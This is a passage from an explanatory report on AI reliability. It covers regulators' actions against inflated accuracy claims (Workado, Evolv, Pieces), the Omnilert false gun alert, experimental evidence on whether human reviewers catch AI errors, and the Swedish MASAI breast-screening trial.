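The guidance is voluntary and doesn't replace each sector's existing safety rules. It warns that AI systems may not meet safety certification standards, and that most international technical standards for AI were designed for ordinary IT. The EU's AI Act goes further by legally requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. According to Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, these include safety components used to manage and operate electricity supply. They add that certified operators, not software assistants, make switching decisions in grid control rooms.

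A New York audit of utilities' AI use found a risk in "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Al-Refai and colleagues want agents to face graded certification like that used in aviation and car safety, with developers providing more evidence the more harm a failure could do. A developer would then need less evidence for an agent that summarises alarms than for one that can disconnect a power line.

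## Accuracy claims before regulators: a text detector, weapons scanners and hospital notes software

Graded certification would make developers prove that a system is fit for use before anyone relied on it. US advertising law requires less, but it already applies to AI products. A company must have evidence for an objective claim about its product before making it. An objective claim is one that evidence can prove true or false, such as "98% accurate".

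### The substantiation rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this rule under a law against deceptive business practices. A company can break it by making a false claim or by making a claim without adequate evidence, so the FTC doesn't have to prove that a product is bad. A seller that claims 98% accuracy based on a guess has broken the rule even if a later test confirms the figure. The company that profits from the claim has to support it, whereas Michigan made benefit claimants disprove a computer's findings. The consumer group Truth in Advertising notes that there is no "AI exemption".

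The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text, requires evidence for the company's claims to be "competent and reliable". It defines this as tests, studies or other expert evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be recent enough, good enough and plentiful enough to support the claim when considered alongside all other relevant evidence. This definition is not specific to software. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) advised clients that the standards for AI were still developing but would probably require information about how a company had trained and tested its model.

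### Workado's 98%

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale, sold an "AI Content Detector" that highlighted sentences in red, orange or green by how likely they were to be AI-written. A subscription cost $49 a month. Workado advertised the detector as 98% accurate, or 98.3% in some places, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway made the model behind Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis and published it on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado neither built nor trained the model, and its 98.3% accuracy figure came from the students' test on academic text.

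Workado promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, although the students had put the word "academic" in the model's name. They had also published results for non-academic text, on which the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text. This was a clear case of distribution shift, in which a model is used on data unlike its training data. Workado ran no tests of its own and advertised the figure for academic text. It also told customers that the detector had learned from blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries, which the FTC alleged was untrue.

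The FTC's April 2025 announcement called 53% the product's "accuracy rate", and an official said the detector did "no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the detector's sensitivity. If half the texts in the students' test were AI-written, and both of their figures came from that test, the specificity was:

2 × 74.5% − 53.2% = 95.8%

The detector would then have wrongly flagged about 4% of human writing, whereas a coin toss would flag half of it. The comparison with a coin is fair for one group of customers, marketers who submitted only AI-written text to see whether a detector would catch it, because accuracy and sensitivity are the same when every text is AI-written.

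Suppose a teacher collects 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. At those rates, the detector would flag 53 of the AI essays and 38 that students wrote themselves, so about four in ten accusations would be false.

### What the order requires

The FTC's final order, approved in August 2025, bars Workado from advertising how well its AI detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The company must keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more years. The order lasts 20 years. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid nothing, but each future violation could cost it up to $53,088.

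The record-keeping terms are more specific to AI than the general definition of evidence. Workado must keep its test data and record where the data came from, how many examples of each kind they contain, and how it kept them separate from training data. It must also document why the test data suit customers' expected use of the product. In 2023, it would have been hard to explain why research abstracts were suitable for testing a marketing tool.

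Workado must have sound evidence each time it repeats a claim. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* takes this to mean that the company must keep retesting and updating its software as language models change. It is reasonable to read the order as requiring retesting, because a detector that recognises text from one year's models may miss text from the next year's. But the order doesn't require updates, as Workado could leave the detector unchanged and stop advertising its accuracy.

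### Evolv's school scanners

In November 2024 the FTC brought a case against Evolv Technologies, whose Express scanners check people for weapons at stadiums, hospitals and more than 800 schools in 40 states. According to the FTC, Evolv advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings without anyone having to empty their pockets, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

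In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials then made the system more sensitive and got a 50% false alarm rate. Elsewhere, scanners flagged laptops, ring binders and water bottles. In 2023 Evolv introduced another setting to catch more knives, but warned that it would still miss some, set off more false alarms and perhaps require extra staff. The company also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. Any detector with an adjustable threshold involves this trade-off between misses and false alarms, but Evolv's advertising had promised both complete detection and few false alarms.

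The complaint, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, alleged that the scanners detect only metal and that the difference between "weapons detection" and a metal detector was "solely a marketing distinction". EFF says a typical contract costs five times as much as traditional metal detectors.

The FTC did not specify in its announcement whether the 50% false alarm rate is a share of the people scanned or a share of the alarms. These two rates were far apart in New York City's 2024 trial of Evolv scanners in the subway. In 2,749 scans, the scanners gave 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. False alarms occurred in 4% of scans, but if each knife set off one alarm, 91% of the alarms were false. A seller could truthfully quote the lower figure, and a critic could just as truthfully quote the higher one. Neither figure measures how many weapons the scanners missed.

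Under the proposed settlement, certain schools could cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The order would also prohibit Evolv from misrepresenting detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs and test results. Evolv could still publish accuracy figures that it can support, although EFF describes the order as a ban on statements about accuracy and asks what the company has left to sell.

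Many customers kept the scanners. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* reports that schools and venues were highly satisfied and had found weapons with them. Finding weapons is a real benefit, but customers usually can't know what the scanners missed.

### An alert that officials had already cancelled

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that looks for guns in footage from a school's existing security cameras. Baltimore County, Maryland, bought it in 2023 and installed it in all 165 of its schools.

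On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice when Omnilert's software flagged what he was holding as a possible gun. According to a lawsuit that Allen and three friends filed in November 2026, the software gave a 90% probability (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the alert and sent it to the school district and police at 7:04 p.m.

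Three officials then examined it and cancelled the alert by 7:06. They were the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a school safety specialist from the county police, according to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). At 7:17 the principal, who had seen the alert but not the cancellation, reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen describes officers getting out of about eight cars with their guns pointed at him, ordering him to his knees and handcuffing him.

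Omnilert maintains that the system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and sending it for human review. The district also said at first that the system had worked as intended. Its reviewers reached the right decision within two minutes. But if the system succeeds whenever a person reviews its alert, a false alert that gets reviewed can't count as a software failure.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education found problems with both the notifications and the school's procedures. The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, and that anyone who enlarged the picture on a phone could miss the message cancelling the alert. The principal had missed it this way. The district said it had trained its principals before switching the system on, but had no attendance records to prove it.

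The inspector general also reported that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police. At those rates, fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects would have required a call.

The lawsuit treats the 99% of alerts that didn't require police as false positives. Matthews points out that some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. But if the district called police about every real gun, fewer than 1% of the alerts it received showed one. Guns are so rare in schools that even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms. An official who took the software's 90% to mean a 90% chance of a gun could have been badly misled.

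The inspector general concluded that the software "did not show any bias" because it detects objects and does not use race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still suspects that race played a part. The inspector general's reason doesn't settle the question, because software can make more mistakes about one group even when race isn't an input, as tests of British police face searches showed. Settling it would require comparing false alert rates across groups.

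The lawsuit described in Griffith (2026), *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for*, alleges that the district had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That seems too strong, since officials had a procedure for cancelling alerts and used it. But they had no reliable way to stop someone from reporting a cancelled alert to the police. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the pupils, recommends sending cancellations automatically to police dispatchers, who would check an alert's status before sending officers. At Kenwood, that could have stopped the police response even though the principal had missed the cancellation message.

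Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a gun that its software allegedly missed. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot dead 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then killed himself. An injured student sued in May 2026, alleging that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how camera position, lighting and distance limit detection. The courts have not ruled on the allegations in either case.

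### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells generative AI that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* gives the company's two main claims as a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement by the AI. Both limits equal 1 in 100,000, so the claims differ only in what the company meant by "critical" and "severe".

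Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated under the state's consumer protection law and announced a settlement in September 2024. He alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

Such a figure can change enormously without any change in the software. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 summaries of 20 statements each and find 1,000 false statements, each in a different summary. They judge 20 of these to be severe. (These numbers are invented.) The company could truthfully advertise any of these rates:

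| What the company counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Summaries with any false statement | 1 in 100 |
| Summaries with a severe false statement | 1 in 5,000 |
| Severe false statements, as a share of all statements | 1 in 100,000 |

If stricter reviewers judged 100 of the errors to be severe, the last rate would rise to 1 in 20,000. If the reviewers had overlooked half of the false statements, the true rates would be about twice as high. Doctors who use the summaries are likely to miss errors that fit what they already believe, so a count based on their complaints could be far too low. The rates also depend on what counts as an error. A summary that leaves out a drug allergy may contain no false statement, but it could be more dangerous than one with a wrong date.

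Two reports of the settlement leave out the word "severe" and describe the figure as a rate for hallucinations in general: Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (2024) and The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. In the invented example, that omission would make an error rate of 1 in 100 look like 1 in 100,000.

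By 2024 Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, they would contain about 54 severe hallucinations. If the rate applied to individual statements instead, and each summary again had 20 statements, they would contain about 1,080.

Supporting the claim would also take a great deal of checking. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding any severe hallucinations to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes per summary, that would take one person about 12 years of full-time work. A company could use software to check the summaries, but it would then need evidence that the software caught severe errors.

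Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and insists that it reported its hallucination rate accurately. It told The HIPAA Journal that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products and that there is no evidence of risk to the public. It also pointed out that there is no industry-wide system for classifying hallucinations in summaries of hospital patients' records, so it had used an independently developed one based on severity. The lack of a standard explains why a company might need to create its own measure, but it is also a reason to publish that measure in full, because hospitals cannot otherwise compare one company's "severe" rating with another's.

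The agreement runs for five years, although Texas can end it after one if Pieces asks. When Pieces advertises a metric, it must explain what the metric means and how the company calculated it. Fox writes in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* that Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor. Pieces must also tell customers what data and models it used to train its products, and what limitations and risks it knows about. It paid no penalty, although state law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to The National Law Review.

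### What action after the sale can change

All of these remedies came after customers had bought the product. Workado ran its advertisements until about June 2024, ten months before the FTC announced its complaint. The FTC acted against Evolv two years after the stabbing. A duty to test a product before deployment could prevent some of the harm, but advertising law applies only once a company has made a claim. A developer can also comply by deleting the accuracy figure from its website and continuing to sell the same software.

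None of the three settlements required regulators to test the product. In its comments on the Workado case, EPIC (2025) asked the FTC to require independent testing, arguing that consumers cannot check AI claims themselves and that a company with a record of false claims cannot be trusted to check its own. The FTC's summary of the final order includes no such requirement. Independent testing would help only if the tester stated clearly what it had measured. In its letter, EPIC itself mistakes AUROCs for accuracy rates when it discusses the sepsis model made by Epic, an unrelated company.

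The argument for these remedies is that they can influence companies that regulators have not investigated. After the Workado case, the law firm Crowell & Moring advised businesses to be careful with performance claims, and Rangel's firm gave similar advice after the Pieces settlement. This suggests that companies are hearing about the cases, but not that their advertising has become more accurate. The orders also make a second offence expensive, and Evolv could lose more money from schools cancelling multi-year contracts than from a modest fine.

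In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. It had accused them of deceiving customers about "Active Listening", a marketing service they advertised as AI-powered.

In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a much broader use of its power over deceptive claims. Its draft policy warns that AI developers may be deceiving consumers if they steer a model's answers, including to comply with state laws such as Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The FTC reasons that companies market their models as helpful, so customers expect the most accurate answers possible. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objects that the proposal does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for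 FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. In the Workado case, the FTC could compare an advertised number with a published test result, but under the new policy it might have to decide for itself which answer to a disputed question was accurate.

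## Whether human checking catches the errors

Toronto's health department, the Home Office and Omnilert all responded to doubts about their software by saying that people review its output. That answer depends on reviewers noticing when the software is wrong. Roseville's police appear to have noticed by reading the plates themselves, but the detective in the Lipps case compared photographs by eye and missed the mistake. Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch errors, because the researchers know which answers are wrong.

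### Doctors and planted errors

In May 2026 the journal *NEJM AI* published a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial's preprint, reports that each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ordinary medical references and recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Half the doctors received the model's recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The trial's public record, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

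Three other doctors marked the answers without knowing who had received the errors. The marking scheme, which Akhtar and colleagues (2025) registered in *Trust or Verify?*, gave participants points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their final choice and their proposed next steps.

| | Correct advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
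| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half of the misled group's cases had correct advice. If that group did as well as the other on those three cases, its score on the flawed ones was:

2 × 73.3% − 84.9% = 61.7%

That is a drop of about 23 points. The drop may have been larger for doctors who read the bad advice, since only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

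The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. If these doctors would have scored 62% on the flawed cases unaided, the errors did them no harm. The cases were also fictitious, and errors in half of them may have made the doctors more suspicious than they would be of a system that is usually right. GPT-4o's age matters less here because the researchers planted the errors.

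*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below its baseline. Experience offers only partial protection. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the least experienced rated 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, while the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

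### What a reviewer adds and subtracts

Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 40% of the errors. The share still wrong is:

5% × (1 − 0.40) = 3%

Reviewers also change some answers that were right. If this one wrongly overrides 1% of the correct answers, the total becomes:

(5% × 0.60) + (95% × 1%) = 3.95%

Above about 2.1% wrongful overrides, the reviewer would create more errors than they removed.

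The 40% also depends on what the reviewer can see. Someone who sees only the machine's output, with no file, photograph or patient to compare it with, can catch only the errors that look wrong on their face. If one error in five is of that kind and the reviewer still notices 40% of those, they catch 8% of all errors, and 4.6% of cases stay wrong. Add the same 1% of wrongful overrides, and the total is about 5.6%, which is worse than the software alone. (All of these rates are invented.)

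Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, put this idea into a mathematical model. Each side holds a number of clues, and the reviewer decides by a weighted sum:

decision score = (weight × reviewer's evidence) + (weight × AI's evidence)

If a reviewer has five clues and the AI has the same five plus five more, the pair is most accurate when the reviewer gives their own view no weight. A reviewer who treats the two views as independent counts the five shared clues twice, and the pair does worse than the AI alone. If such a reviewer also gives the AI's view full weight and has more than half of the AI's clues, a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate. "Clues" here include ways of reasoning, so a reviewer who reads the same file differently can still add something.

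### Ignoring advice that was right

Kong and colleagues fitted their model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone was more accurate than people working with it. In this setting people trusted the AI too little, so a warning about automation bias could have made them less accurate.

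In a quiz experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 1.7% of the time. Expertise can make people more likely to reject correct advice. In three conditions of the experiment in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors ignored correct suggestions more often than lay participants did. Members of the public can also fail to get good information from a chatbot. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* found that chatbot users were less likely than a control group to name a relevant medical condition, and no better at deciding what to do next.

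A person working with an AI can still do better than either would alone. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tested this with debt cases from Los Angeles in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). When a person sued for a debt doesn't respond, the court must still check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that judged whether each requirement was met and quoted the passages it relied on. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it.

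Unaided students had an average error rate of about 11.6% across seven requirements, compared with 7.3% for the assistant alone and 6.3% for students using the assistant. Assisted students made fewer errors than both unaided students and the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although their lead over the assistant was not statistically significant. They also worked about a quarter faster than unaided students.

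Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, yet the error rate fell by only one point. If the students caught just over half, about 3.6 points of the remaining error rate were assistant mistakes they missed. The other 2.7 points or so must have been new errors, which students made by rejecting correct recommendations. A court that counted only the mistakes its reviewers caught would greatly overestimate how much they improved accuracy.

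### Why reviewers miss errors

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees or thinks of. When a machine gives its answer first, the reviewer tends to look for reasons to accept it. People also anchor on their own answers. In the quiz experiment, when a team started with a wrong answer and one of two AIs gave the same answer, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned correct answers in more than 10% of cases.

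Checking also takes effort. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra work, or when they liked AI more. Los Angeles court attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. The court granted all 92 requests in one random sample, although Worledge and colleagues found defects in six that should have stopped the judgment. No AI was involved, but the sample shows that hurried human reviewers can miss such defects.

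Frequent false alarms lead people to dismiss alerts, a habit known as alert fatigue. A Michigan nurse who ignored every alert from Epic's first sepsis model would have been right 88% of the time, so experience would have seemed to justify the habit. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that reviewers also become less vigilant when a system seldom fails.

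Explanations often don't help people spot errors. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they were shown predictions from a deliberately biased AI. Adding explanations raised it to only 63.9%, a difference that could be chance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of a biased answer either. In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning did make participants less likely to ignore correct advice. A persuasive explanation may therefore raise trust in both right and wrong answers. Fluent language could make this worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

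A reviewer who overrules an AI may be blamed if the AI was right. In one experiment, more than 1,300 mock jurors considered a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, told Medicine@Brown (2025) that missing something an AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. Radiologists who know this have a reason to follow the AI's flags even when they disagree. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong reduced the blame. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, half the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did when told the AI's error rate, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

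### Designs that improve the check

According to research summarised in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the machine's can reduce over-reliance on it. In another mock-juror study, described by Penn State, jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against a radiologist who had read a scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than against one who had also read it beforehand. But two readings take longer, as Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC (2026), and the quiz teams show that a mistaken first judgement can become entrenched if a second source agrees with it.

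There is strong support for giving checkers evidence separate from the software's output. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was at the appointment can compare the note with what was said, but omissions are harder to catch than false statements because nothing on the page looks wrong. The Los Angeles assistant's quotations made checking faster because students could go straight to the passage, but quotations can't help students notice a relevant page that the software failed to find.

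Other AI models can supply a second opinion. A follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained errors. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light would mislead doctors if the three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

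The evidence on time and authority comes mostly from real cases rather than controlled trials. The law students had up to ten minutes per case, compared with the court's four, but nobody tested the assistant under both limits. In Poland, job-centre advisers were formally allowed to overrule an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups. The EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some managers discouraged or banned overrides.

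An operator can also plant errors to measure its reviewers' catch rate. Airports similarly insert fake weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tell screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends the practice to keep reviewers alert.

### Rules that require a human in the loop

European law relies heavily on human review. Besides the AI Act's oversight requirement, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated processing. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the AI Act mentions automation bias by name.

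There are good reasons for such rules. A person can listen to an explanation, notice circumstances the software can't record and stop an obvious mistake, as Baltimore County's reviewers did when they cancelled the alert about Taki Allen. Some of the most alarming experiments may also exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did work like their real jobs.

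However, a study of professionals doing familiar work also found serious problems with oversight. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to. Some received advice from an AI designed to be fair and others from one that favoured men and Germans. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not the AI was biased. Biased advice shifted their choices towards the groups it favoured, and people advised by the fair AI sometimes overrode it to suit their own prejudices. In interviews, participants tended to put their employer's interests before fairness.

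A rule that requires only a human signature can also make a poor system look safe enough to use. The EDPS warns that organisations may skip proper testing because they expect staff to catch the errors, and may then blame those staff when something goes wrong.

A regulator also cannot tell whether human checking works from how often reviewers agree with the system. An audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation 95% of the time. Officers may have approved almost everything without thinking, but a perfect reviewer would also have agreed 95% of the time if the system was right that often. To distinguish these cases, an auditor would need to know how often officers were right when they disagreed with the system, and how many of its mistakes they let through. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend that rules requiring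 tests of an AI system also require tests of the decisions people make with it.

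## Swedish breast screening: a reliability claim tested by randomised trial

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening tested the decisions radiologists made with the software, which is the kind of test Gaudeul and colleagues want rules to require. Studies of stored mammograms had already suggested that AI could match or beat breast radiologists, but the Lund University researchers knew of no earlier randomised trial when they began enrolling women in April 2021. Their trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI.

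### One reader or two

In European screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram because one may notice a cancer that the other misses. This takes a lot of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the trial used AI to reduce the number of second readings.

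The software was version 1.7 of Transpara, a neural network from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. It gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms receiving each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists saw only after looking at the mammogram without the marks. Radiologists were instructed to recall women in the riskiest 1% for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

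The expected saving follows from the rule:

(0.9 × 1 reading) + (0.1 × 2 readings) = 1.1 readings per woman

The expected number of readings was 45% lower than with the usual two per examination, and the trial measured a reduction of 44%. The researchers counted readings rather than hours. They could not calculate in advance whether removing most second readings would lead radiologists to miss more cancers.

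### A fair comparison

The hospital's image system randomly assigned each mammogram to a group after a radiographer had taken it, so nobody chose which women's mammograms the AI would score. Tesla drivers, by contrast, choose when to switch on Full Self-Driving, so the system's crash record partly reflects their choices. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, which helped even out differences in skill.

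The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did, and this may have affected how carefully they read the mammograms. The trial also tested the scores, the marks and the recall instruction together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The researchers ran a safety check after about 80,000 women had joined, requiring the AI group to have more than 3 detected cancers per 1,000 women. The AI group had 6.1, so the trial continued. The other group had 5.1. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added cancers diagnosed later.

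| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

### Why finding more cancers is not enough

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers at screening, with almost no increase in false positives. Screening can also find more cancers through overdiagnosis, which means detecting tumours that would never have caused harm. Some tumours grow so slowly that a woman would die of something else without noticing them, and finding one exposes her to treatment she doesn't need.

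The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening does not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. Harmless tumours cause no symptoms, so they are unlikely to be found between screenings. Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. If the extra detections include dangerous tumours, interval cancers should become less common.

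Sensitivity does not fully avoid the problem, because the cancers found at screening appear in both parts of the fraction:

sensitivity = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)

The AI group's sensitivity was 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%. If the group had had 93 interval cancers, like the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About 70% of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if the extra detections had prevented no interval cancers.

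Counting both kinds, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random allocation should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers at the start, so the 65 extra diagnoses must be some mixture of cancers found earlier, overdiagnosis and chance. The next screening round could help separate these explanations, because if many cancers in the AI group were found early, radiologists should find fewer there next time.

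Nereo Segnan and Antonio Ponti, commenting on the interim results, wanted to know whether overdiagnosis explained the higher number of in situ cancers, according to Springer Medicine. These are abnormal cells that have not invaded nearby tissue and may never do so. In the full results there were 68 in the AI group and 45 in the other. Hernström and colleagues found that about half of the increase was high-grade, the more worrying kind, and that the lowest grade had not increased. The AI group also had 53 more invasive cancers, mostly small and without spread to the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes this pattern as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The pattern makes it unlikely that all the extra cancers were harmless, but a small invasive tumour can also grow too slowly to cause harm.

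Trials of AI in colonoscopy raise the same question. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors using AI found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without AI. Most of the gain was in small growths, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients developed cancer.

The rate of interval cancers is a proxy for the most important outcome, whether fewer women die. Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, told Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the rate is a "very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". The trial was not designed to measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

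### What "non-inferior" means

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the existing one by no more than a margin set in advance, rather than whether it is better. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, which here was less work for radiologists. In exchange, the researchers were willing to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The group without AI had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the margin allowed about one more for every 2,800 women screened.

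The AI group's rate was 1.55 per 1,000, which gives a ratio of 0.88, or 12% fewer. To pass, the whole 95% confidence interval had to lie below 1.20. The interval depends on how many cancers occurred:

0.88 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)) ≈ 0.65 to 1.18

The method passed narrowly and would have failed with a margin of 10%. The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant, because the confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

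Gommers and colleagues describe the rate as non-inferior, but some publicity went further. ScreenPoint Medical said in *MASAI RCT* (2026) that its product had contributed to a 12% reduction in interval cancers, with 27% fewer of the aggressive kind. The second figure comes from 43 cancers with AI against 59 without, and by the same formula the true difference could be anything from about half as many with AI to 8% more. Live Science reported that the trial was the first to show AI improving the outcomes of patients with breast cancer. The trial supports the more modest but still useful conclusion that screening with AI found more cancers with far fewer readings, and that any increase in interval cancers was probably below 20%.

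The trial included 106,000 women, but they had only 175 interval cancers, too few to confirm a 12% reduction. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need roughly 1.1 million women for an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Where the result may not apply

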